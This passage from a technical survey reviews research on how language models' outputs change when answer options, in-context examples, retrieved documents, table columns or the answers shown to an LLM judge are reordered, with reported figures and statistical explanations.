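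PriDe did not help here either. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and applied PriDe to the positions of the options instead of their letters. The gap between average and worst-order accuracy widened from 10.4 to 12.5 points. Most of the harm was on the three smallest datasets, where a prior estimated from 5% of the questions is mostly noise. They conclude, as Zong and colleagues' results suggested, that most of the sensitivity is specific to the question.

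Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, a much smaller model with 421 million parameters. Laya changed its answer under at least one reordering on 25.8% of 951 questions, and on 19.7% of those in English. Each question was tried in three to six orders, so these rates aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' figure for pairs. The evidence is also weaker, because a language model wrote and labelled the questions, then discarded those on which its answers were inconsistent. Wrong labels don't affect the flip rate, which needs no answer key, but the filter probably removed ambiguous questions, which are the most likely to flip. Fine-tuning on shuffled options reduced the rate to 7.2%, compared with 11.4% after fine-tuning on the same data without shuffling.

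When Khan and L sorted the questions by the model's confidence, reordering the options changed the answer on 54% of the least confident third, 16% of the middle third and 8% of the most confident third. This fits the 2023 conjecture that order affects the answer mainly when a model is unsure which option to choose. Low confidence is therefore an easy way to flag answers that may depend on order, though it misses the confident answers that change.

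## Reordering the examples in a prompt

A user can teach a language model a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain one review labelled "negative" and one labelled "positive", followed by a new review and the word "Sentiment:". The model's next word is its label for the new review. The model's weights do not change, so everything specific to the task has to come from the prompt.

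Reordering examples is a simpler test than reordering answer options because there are no letters to map back to the original options. The model should be invariant, giving the new review the same label whatever the order of the examples.

Language models in 2021 were very sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) reports that a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labelled 88.5% of test reviews correctly when given two example reviews with the negative one first. Reversing the two examples lowered its accuracy to 51.3%, about what guessing would give. With four examples, reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

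Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orderings of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes, and saw accuracy range from about 50% to over 85%. An ordering that worked for one model often failed for another. For example, one ordering scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. Larger models were less sensitive to order on only some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the four best orderings beat the average ordering by less than a percentage point on film reviews, but by ten points at separating subjective from objective sentences.

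### Choosing an ordering without labelled data

Someone with a few hundred labelled cases can try many orderings and keep the best. Lu and colleagues wanted a method for people whose only labelled cases are the examples in the prompt. They had noticed that most bad orderings make the model give nearly every input the same label, which can be detected without knowing the right labels.

For each of the 24 orderings, they let the model continue the prompt, so that it writes new reviews of its own. They discard the labels it attaches, which may be wrong, and pool the reviews into a probing set. The model then labels the whole probing set under each ordering, and each ordering gets the score

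GlobalE = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the probing set that receives label v, and the sum runs over the labels. If the model splits 24 reviews evenly between two labels, the score is 0.69. If it gives 23 of them the same label, the score is 0.17. Lu and colleagues keep the four highest-scoring orderings.

Across eleven classification tasks, this method raised accuracy by an average of 13% relative to the average ordering. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 went from 66.8% to 81.8% on film reviews, while the four best orderings, chosen using the correct answers, reached 86.1%. The method lowered accuracy in some cases, although Lu and colleagues call it a safe option that at worst helps only a little. The smallest GPT-2, for example, fell from 49.2% to 46.1% on a question-sorting task. The score is also higher for orderings that produce evenly spread labels, so it would favour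 the wrong orderings on a task where nearly all inputs belong to one class. The method only picks an ordering, so the model remains as order-sensitive as before.

### Three biases and a correction

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases. Majority label bias favours the most common labels among the examples. Common token bias favours words common in the model's training text. On a balanced task with 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 classified nearly 90% of the reviews as negative. Only recency bias can explain why order matters, since the other two depend on which examples and labels the prompt contains.

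Their remedy, contextual calibration, starts from a general formula for adjusting the label probabilities p:

q = softmax(Wp + b).

Fitting the matrix W and the vector b normally requires labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead replace the new review with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and record the model's label probabilities p₀ for it. They set b to zero and make W a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p₀(v), so each label v has the score p(v)/p₀(v). The prediction is the label with the highest score.

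With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. If the same prompt gives a real review a 58% chance, contextual calibration divides each label's probability for the review by its probability for "N/A". The scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the label changes to negative. PriDe, the correction for answer letters, also divides by an estimated preference, but estimates it by rotating the options. Contextual calibration makes a separate estimate for every ordering of the examples, because it puts "N/A" after the same examples in the same order as the review.

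The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 points. With four film reviews as examples, it raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 59.1% to 79.9% and reduced the standard deviation over different sets of examples from 10.2 to 7.8 points. When Lu and colleagues applied it to every ordering of two-example prompts with GPT-2, accuracy was much higher but still varied widely between orderings. One possible reason, which also limited PriDe, is that the effect of order differs from one input to the next.

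### Why the order should not matter

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and before any flips every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given θ, a particular sequence of n flips with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because each head contributes a factor θ and each tail a factor 1 − θ. It makes no difference where in the sequence the heads fall. Bayes' rule weights each θ by this product, and the probability that the next flip is heads is the weighted average of θ:

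P(heads next) = ∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ / ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

The integrals run from 0 to 1, and the last step uses ∫ θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. After two heads and two tails, the answer is 3/6 for all six possible orders.

The same argument applies to labelled examples. Let θ be the unknown rule that links reviews to labels. If the examples are independent draws from one source, their joint probability under any θ is a product with one factor per example, so it does not depend on their order. A Bayesian would therefore ignore the order, whatever their prior over the rules.

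Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if all its reorderings have the same probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that the argument also holds in reverse. By a theorem of de Finetti, any model that gives exchangeable probabilities to sequences of every length is, under mild conditions, averaging over some θ exactly as a Bayesian would. A model whose predictions depend on the order of the examples is therefore not doing Bayesian inference on independent draws.

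A model that is sensitive to the order of its examples might still be doing Bayesian inference, but under different assumptions about how the examples were generated. If someone may have swapped a coin halfway through a series of flips, the latest flips are better evidence about the next one, and a Bayesian would give them more weight. Users rarely state in a prompt that the examples are independent draws, so some preference for recent examples need not be a mistake in reasoning, though it is a mistake by the standard of a user who knows that the order is arbitrary.

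### Testing language models on coin flips

Falck and colleagues test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Write Z₁, Z₂, … for the successive items. Given the first n of them, the model's prediction for the next item must equal its prediction for any later one:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k.

If a model generates further flips, adds them to the prompt and predicts again, its prediction should therefore stay the same on average. The Bayesian formula meets this condition. After one head, it predicts heads with probability 2/3. A generated flip is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 2/4. The average is still 2/3.

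Falck and colleagues showed 50 coin flips to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models, and let each model continue the sequence. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 flips. Most models also failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on made-up records of symptoms and diseases. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The long continuations are the weaker part of the evidence because, as they note, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step will have made at least one error in 22% of runs after 25 steps and in 63% after 100.

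A model can also pass this test and still be order-sensitive. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave open models such as Llama 3.1 8B a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway. The ordinary Bayesian formula did not match the models' predictions. A rule that discounts old evidence matched them better, in some cases almost perfectly. The rule keeps two running totals, α for heads and β for tails, and predicts heads with probability α/(α + β). At each flip it multiplies both totals by a number γ slightly below 1, then adds 1 to the total for the side that came up. If γ = 1 and both totals start at 1, the rule becomes the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k heads in n flips.

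When γ is below 1, the order of the flips affects the prediction. For γ = 0.9, the predicted probability of heads is 0.46 after two heads then two tails, and 0.54 after two tails then two heads. This rule still satisfies the martingale property exactly. With N = α + β, the rule gives the next flip a probability α/N of being heads, so the expected next prediction is (γα + α/N)/(γN + 1), which simplifies to α/N, the current prediction. The violations that Falck and colleagues found show that the models are not exchangeable, but passing their test would not have ruled out recency bias. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the coin really did change, so discounting early flips was sensible, and we cannot tell from the result whether the models would also discount the early flips of a coin that stays the same.

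*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compared the predictions of seven open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with the formula (k + 1)/(n + 2), for k heads in n flips, over 100 flips. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Neither error implies order sensitivity, since a rule can react too little or too much to the number of heads and still ignore their order. A direct test would show a model the same flips in several orders and compare its predictions, which would take little compute.

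### Recent language models

Few studies have measured how example order affects current models. The most direct is *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano on classification, mathematics and exam questions. For each task, the researchers drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions.

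Reordering a fixed set of examples changed accuracy by an average standard deviation of 1.97 points, compared with 2.25 points for swapping in a different set while holding the order fixed. This suggests that order deserves nearly as much effort as the choice of examples, which is where prompt writers usually focus. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered more than the choice of examples, at 2.34 points against 1.98.

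Two points is still much less than the variation reported in 2021. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, Li and colleagues report an average of 2.7 points across their models, while Lu and colleagues found 7 to 12 points for GPT-2, although the older figures also reflect changes in which examples the prompt contained. Some of the two points is probably chance. If an 80%-accurate model's answers to 500 questions were redrawn at random for every ordering, its score would vary by about 1.8 points even if no ordering were better than another. The measure also doesn't show how often reordering changes individual answers (the flip rate).

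Li and colleagues also looked for good orderings by trying up to 128 of them on labelled development data. The orderings chosen this way reached about 99% of the best possible accuracy on classification tasks and over 95% on tasks with free-form answers. The second figure is less impressive because an average ordering could come close to it. If accuracy varies across orderings with a standard deviation of two points and the best of 128 scores 85%, the average should be about 80%, which is 94% of the best. Good orderings did not carry over between two sets of mathematics problems. The study leaves out the full-size GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models, and comparable figures for the strongest models of 2026 seem to be missing.

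### Tables, where the examples are a set

Tabular foundation models also learn from examples in context, but the examples are rows of a table. The user supplies labelled rows, such as patients with known diagnoses, along with rows to classify, and a transformer predicts the missing labels without further training. Because rows have clear boundaries, designers can leave out the signals that mark their order. Doing this with ordinary text takes extra work. For example, McIlroy-Young and colleagues altered a language model's attention mask for the examples in a sentiment prompt.

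The order of a table's rows, the order of its columns and the numbering of its classes should not matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these symmetries three leading models have.

| Model | Row order | Column order, as released | Column order, after an edit | Class order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | invariant once a row signature is off | sensitive | invariant to swaps within column pairs and to reordering the pairs | sensitive |
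| TabICLv2 | invariant | sensitive | invariant to rotating the columns | sensitive |
| Mitra | invariant | invariant | no edit needed | sensitive |

The edits need no retraining. In TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues set the weights that encode column position to zero, and in TabICLv2 they removed the rotary position encoding. Accuracy on 49 classification datasets stayed essentially the same. Without the edits, permuting the columns changed accuracy on a dataset by up to 8 points.

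Their summary says these one-line edits give "exact column invariance", but the invariance holds only for some permutations. A table with ten columns has 3,628,800 possible column orderings. The edited TabPFNv2 is guaranteed to treat 3,840 of them alike, and the edited TabICLv2 only the 10 rotations. Other reorderings change which columns the model groups together. Of the three models, only Mitra is invariant to every column ordering, up to rounding.

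Sensitivity to class order takes more computation to remove. Biloš and colleagues split a problem with C classes into C yes-or-no problems, one per class, and ran the model on each. This made the predictions independent of class order on every dataset without loss of accuracy, but it takes C runs instead of one.

Building the symmetries in from the start lowered the score in one experiment. Biloš and colleagues retrained TabICLv1, an older model, in four versions. The standard version scored 82.9%. Removing the position encoding lowered the score by 0.8 points, and making the output independent of class order lowered it by 0.3. Doing both lowered it by 2.6 points, more than the two separate drops combined.

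The loss arises when a model compresses each row into a summary that ignores which column each value came from. Suppose a table has three columns of zeros and ones, and the label equals the first column. The rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) then look identical to the model although their labels differ, and no such model can classify more than 6 of the 8 possible rows correctly. The specification requires only that predictions stay the same when the columns are reordered in the same way for all rows, so a model can still compare each column with the labels. Mitra keeps a separate token for every cell and takes in the labels from the first layer, and Biloš and colleagues suspect that this is how it avoids the problem.

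*Towards Universal Neural Inference* (Brahmavar, Li and Oliva, 2025) presents ASPIRE, a model that treats both the labelled examples and the features within each example as unordered sets. It attaches to every value a representation of its feature's written description, so a 32 under "age" is represented differently from a 32 under "BMI", regardless of column order.

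## Moving the relevant document in a long prompt

A language model can't answer from a company's files or yesterday's news unless the text is in its prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation adds that text automatically. A search system picks the passages that best match the user's question, software pastes them into the prompt, usually before the question, and the model answers from them. If one passage contains the answer, the reply should be the same whether that passage comes first or twelfth. But the passages are exchangeable only if their order carries no information, and search results are normally sorted from best to worst match.

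### Twenty documents, one answer

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, paired 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google with the Wikipedia paragraphs that answer them. They placed each paragraph among 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the passages a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Twenty documents came to about 2,900 tokens. They varied the answer document's position in the list and counted a reply as correct if it contained a right answer. For comparison, they ran each question with no documents and with the answer document alone.

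| Accuracy with 20 documents, % | No documents | Answer document alone | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |

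GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy follows the U shape the paper is known for, higher when the answer is near the start or end of the prompt and lower in the middle. It varies by 22 points across positions, and when the answer is in the tenth document, the model does worse than with no documents. The prompt may partly explain this last result. Liu and colleagues asked for an answer based only on the search results, which discourages a model that has missed the right passage from answering from memory.

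The other models show the pattern less clearly. Accuracy varies with position by only 4.2 points for Claude-1.3 and 4.5 points for MPT-30B-Instruct, while LongChat-13B is generally more accurate when the answer document is near the start. All three are more accurate at every position than they are with no documents. Distractors reduce MPT-30B-Instruct's accuracy far more than position does, since even with the answer document in the best position, its accuracy is 25.6 points lower than with that document alone.

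A model might favour early documents because it has learned that search results come in order of relevance. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. This slightly reduced the advantage of placing the relevant document first, but the accuracy curve remained U-shaped. The curve was also U-shaped when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although accuracy rose.

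Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask and so reads the documents in both directions, had a spread of only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those it was trained on. This fits *The Cost of Context* (2026), which attributes the U shape to a causal mask that favours the start and position encodings that favour the end. Training data may matter too. A later paper with the same main title, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), reports that models favour the start when trained on tasks that require recalling distant text and the end when trained on tasks weighted towards recent text, and that training on both produces the U shape.

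### Position, distance and length

Suppose a prompt lists n documents followed by a question, and document p contains the answer. There are then n − p documents between the answer and the question, so any two of position, distance from the question and total length determine the third. If n is fixed, moving the answer document one place later also moves it one place closer to the question, so measuring accuracy at each position does not separate the effect of distance from the start from the effect of distance from the question.

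Changing the length of the list helps, although it always changes at least two of the three quantities. Adding documents after the answer increases distance and length without changing the answer's position, while adding them before it increases position and length without changing its distance. Liu and colleagues' three list lengths allow both comparisons. The figures below are for the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

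| Place of the answer document | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 76.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| 5th | 61.0 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
| 10th | 62.5 | 54.1 | 50.5 |
| Last | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the answer was near the start or end of the list. With the answer in the tenth document, adding 20 more documents after it lowered accuracy by 12 points. Neither distance from the question nor list length alone explains this drop. The model scored 73.4% with the answer in the first of 30 documents, which is even further from the question, and accuracy with the answer in the last document stayed near 63% as the list tripled in length. A longer list hurt accuracy mainly by putting more documents between the two ends.

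When the question follows the documents, the last document is close to both the question and the start of the reply. Putting the question first separates these two distances. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested this in *Mixing Matters*, using Liu and colleagues' ten-document questions and small models without instruction training. One was a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending back to earlier tokens. With the question after the documents, its accuracy was 7 points higher when the answer was in the last document than when it was in the middle. With the question first, the advantage shrank to 1 point, although the last document was still next to the reply. The advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from being near the question.

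Prompt layout could also create a preference. Putting the question both before and after the documents raised the same model's advantage for the start from 0 to 10.3 points, whereas Liu and colleagues found that this repetition barely changed their models' curves. In a transformer, a different prompt template cut the advantage for the start from 7 points to 0.5. These layout tests used at most 200 questions, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but a curve measured with one template may not hold for another. *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) also links the size of the relevant passage to the severity of the position effect.

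### The same test on models of 2026

The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues, whose exam results appear above, repeats the twenty-document design with the same eight models. It takes 500 questions in each of four languages from MLQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset, and places the answer document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The models answered with their thinking modes off.

| Spread over five positions, points | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
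|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

All the spreads are below 10 points. GPT-5.2 has a spread of 2.7 points here, compared with 20.8 on Chinese exam questions, so a general weakness in Chinese probably didn't cause the larger spread. Li and colleagues conclude that the spread shrinks as models grow, but the trend is weak if the smallest model is excluded. DeepSeek-V4's spread averages 4.1 points over the four languages, the same as that of the far smaller Qwen3-8B.

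Some of these spreads may be due to chance. If moving the document flipped whether the reply was correct on 10% of 500 questions, and no position was better than another, the gap between the best and worst of five positions would still average about 2.3 points. GPT-5.2's results are therefore compatible with no preference for any position, and also with a flip rate of 10% or more. However, Li and colleagues see a U shape in most models' curves, so chance does not explain all of the differences.

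The distractors also make this test easier than a real search. Li and colleagues drew 19 documents at random from the same dataset, so most are unrelated to the question, while the 2023 distractors were the closest wrong matches a search system could find. Random distractors alone probably don't explain the flatter curves, because the 2023 study also found a U shape with random distractors. But the small spreads show only that current models can find a document that stands out.

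With thinking on, the curves for DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are flatter still. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2. They attributed 38.4% of the gains to reconciling conflicting documents and 27.7% to picking out the most relevant one, and could not explain the rest. The sample excludes questions on which thinking hurt, so it can't show how often that happened.

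### Distractors that look like answers

*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) finds that realistic distractors matter more than position. The paper calls a passage a hard distractor if it doesn't contain the answer but the model, shown only that passage, still tries to answer the question more than 80% of the time. With one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 79.0% and 82.7%, depending on where the relevant passage was placed. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points.

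They then gave four models the top five passages from a real search system, arranged in five ways, including the search ranking, its reverse, a random shuffle and an order that put the top-ranked passages in each model's best positions. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 71.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 74.3% to 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling.

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the search system, which ranks hard distractors near the top along with the relevant passages, so an order that favours the relevant passages also favours the distractors. Improving the search therefore helps more than optimising the passage order. These results are averages over 1,500 questions, though, and individual answers may still change with the order.

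Position can matter more when the model reads images as well as text. *Lost at the End* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering from ten retrieved passages, scored 45.2% with the relevant passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. The gap was smaller but still present in a 32-billion-parameter model. By contrast, *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that relevant passages worked best near the end for text questions that need several passages. Developers therefore can't rely on one rule for where to put the best passage.

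### Several relevant documents

Some questions need facts from two documents, which adds the distance between them to the things that can vary. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) defines a measure for this, called dispersion. Let L be the length of the whole text, S the length of the relevant parts and H the length from the start of the first relevant part to the end of the last. Then

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S),

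the share of the irrelevant text that lies between relevant parts. For two relevant documents among 18 of equal length, it is 0 if they are neighbours and 1 if they are first and last.

In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) used 18 documents, two of them relevant, and divided the list into a beginning, middle and end of six documents each. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that chain two facts from Wikipedia, moving both relevant documents to another third changed accuracy by 8.31 points on average, while moving them apart within a third changed it by 1.87 points. They conclude that position matters but the distance between the documents doesn't. However, at most four documents can separate the two within a third, compared with 16 in the full list, so this comparison covers only short distances.

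Their abstract also says that accuracy collapses to the level of the worse-placed document. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both documents at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each position. The 21.5% is about halfway between the lower score and the average of the other two, so "collapse" is an overstatement. Their claim that the models mostly fail to find the documents, rather than to combine them, is better supported. When the prompt named the two relevant documents, accuracy with both in the last third rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B matched the accuracy it had when given only the two relevant documents.

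### Longer inputs

Twenty documents fill a small part of the input that current models accept. *HELMET* (2024) placed answers at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models mostly did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with it in the middle than at the start, so the U-shaped pattern reported in 2023 did not simply carry over to longer inputs.

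Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the largest recent drops in accuracy, in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, by moving the question instead of a document. They embedded a school mathematics problem in about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler and compared accuracy with the problem at the end and in the middle. Among solved problems at 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8%, while three of four newer models stayed within four points. Among unsolved problems, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points, including three that ran with thinking on.

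These drops probably come as much from confusion about which problem to solve as from position, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate the two. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within four points of their best placement. With unrelated prose as filler, which is more like a set of irrelevant documents, three of the five older models stayed within four points at every length, but Qwen 2.5 7B lost about 30 points at 64,000 tokens. Each condition had only about 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

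Evidence on stronger models is less direct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When models had to choose the sentence missing from a report, error rates were highest for gaps early in the text and fell towards the end. But each gap has a different missing sentence, so the early gaps could have been harder to fill regardless of their position. A report's paragraphs also can't be reordered freely. Some models now accept a million tokens, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that published diagnostics of where a model's attention goes stop at 128,000.

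## Swapping the two answers shown to a model that judges

A request for a travel blog post has no single right reply, so developers often compare systems by showing a language model the request and two replies and asking which is better. Researchers call this model an LLM judge. Developers use its verdicts to rank systems on leaderboards and sometimes as training data. A reward model instead scores one reply to a request, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely.

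Two answers have only two orders, so the requirement on a judge fits into one equation. For answers X and Y,

P(first answer wins | X, Y) = P(second answer wins | Y, X).

Both sides are the probability that X wins. If the judge may declare a tie, the probability of a tie must also be the same in both orders.

### First-place preference and the tie rule

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made LLM judges popular and measured their position bias. The researchers wrote 80 open-ended questions, called MT-Bench, and had GPT-3.5 answer each one twice. Three LLM judges then compared the two answers in both orders.

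| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, % | First answer both times, % | Second answer both times, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |

Much of Claude-v1's preference for the first answer was due to the assistant's name. With the assistants renamed in the prompt, it chose the first answer in both orders on only 11.2% of questions and the second on 28.7%. The test is also hard because both answers come from the same system, and even people sometimes can't tell which is better. Swapping the answers should change judges' verdicts less often when the systems being compared really differ.

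Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed two remedies. The cautious one is to run the judge in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise call a tie. The other, which takes less computation, is to put the answers in a random order for each question. They used the cautious method, and other developers adopted it too. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), this method is also common in producing preference data for training.

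The tie rule combines the same two runs whichever answer the user lists first, so a deterministic judge's final verdict can't depend on the order. If the judge samples its replies, the probabilities of the final verdicts don't depend on the order either. Lists of more than two answers need more runs, because the equivalent method combines the model's outputs over many orderings.

### Why close answers flip

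In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 15 judges on 22 tasks in more than 150,000 evaluations. Position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers, and only weakly on the length of the prompt.

Suppose a judge gives answers X and Y merit scores x and y, and adds a bonus b to whichever comes first. With X first, X wins if x + b > y. With X second, it wins if x > y + b. The verdict therefore flips when x and y differ by less than b. Under these assumptions, counting a flipped verdict as a tie can deny the better answer a win but can't make it lose, because an answer that wins in both orders must have the higher merit score.

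Suppose the judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions. X is better by more than the bonus on 38 questions, and Y on 42. On the other 20, the gap is smaller than the bonus, and each system is slightly better on 10. Y is therefore the better system, by 52 questions to 48.

| Procedure | X wins | Y wins | Ties | Runs of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 58 | 42 | 0 | 100 |
| Random order, on average | 48 | 52 | 0 | 100 |
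| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 38 | 42 | 20 | 200 |

With X always first, the judge wrongly ranks X above Y, because all 20 close questions go to X. Random order gives the right totals on average, but chance decides how the close questions split. X would still come out ahead in about 13% of random draws and tie with Y in another 12%. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, X would come out ahead in only about 0.2% of draws. Randomizing therefore corrects a ranking over many questions, but each verdict on a close pair still depends on which answer came first. Running both orders puts Y ahead every time and identifies the 20 verdicts that depended on order.

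The tie rule lowers accuracy on pairs with a known better answer. A judge that is right in both orders on 70% of pairs, wrong in both on 10% and inconsistent on 20% averages 80% accuracy when run once. Under the tie rule it scores 70% if ties count as wrong, so the loss is half the flip rate. A different paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (2026), found losses of 3 to 13 points on the adversarial pairs of LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. On the paper's other comparisons, swapping raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points, and the gains for the other three models were too small to be significant.

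*JudgeLM* (2023) criticises the rule as a compromise that doubles the computation without making the judge more reliable. The judge does remain as sensitive to order as before, but the procedure as a whole is invariant. JudgeLM instead fine-tunes the judge on pairs in both orders.

### Judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released by April 2026. They measured flip rates for 17 of them on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

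| Flip rate, % | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9 | 36.7 |
| Mean of 17 judges | 9.9 | 17.3 |

The two best judges on JudgeBench rarely change their verdict when the answers are swapped, but several cheaper judges that developers use in production do so on a quarter or more of the benchmark's pairs. Norman and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the rates could differ with reasoning on.

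Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself the most over repeated MT-Bench runs (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but also had the largest position bias. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, almost as often as Qwen, but it had little preference for either position and agreed with itself the least of any judge. Many of its changes are therefore probably run-to-run noise, which *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) proposes to measure by repeating identical trials.

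Norman and colleagues' bias scores need more caution than their flip rates. They define bias as the distance between 50% and the share of runs in which the first answer wins. If a judge always picks a winner, a pair in which the same answer wins in both orders gives one win to each position. Only flips can then move the share away from 50%, so the flip rate must be at least twice the bias. But Qwen 3 8B has a bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of only 0.189, and on MT-Bench nine of the 17 judges have flip rates below twice their bias. Ties may be the reason, because if a judge ignores order but declares ties on 20% of pairs, the first answer wins 40% of runs, which would count as a bias of 0.1.

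A flip rate above 50% is clear evidence of order sensitivity. If a judge picks X with probability p in each run regardless of the order, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across judges from four older open model families, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so random noise alone can't explain that rate.

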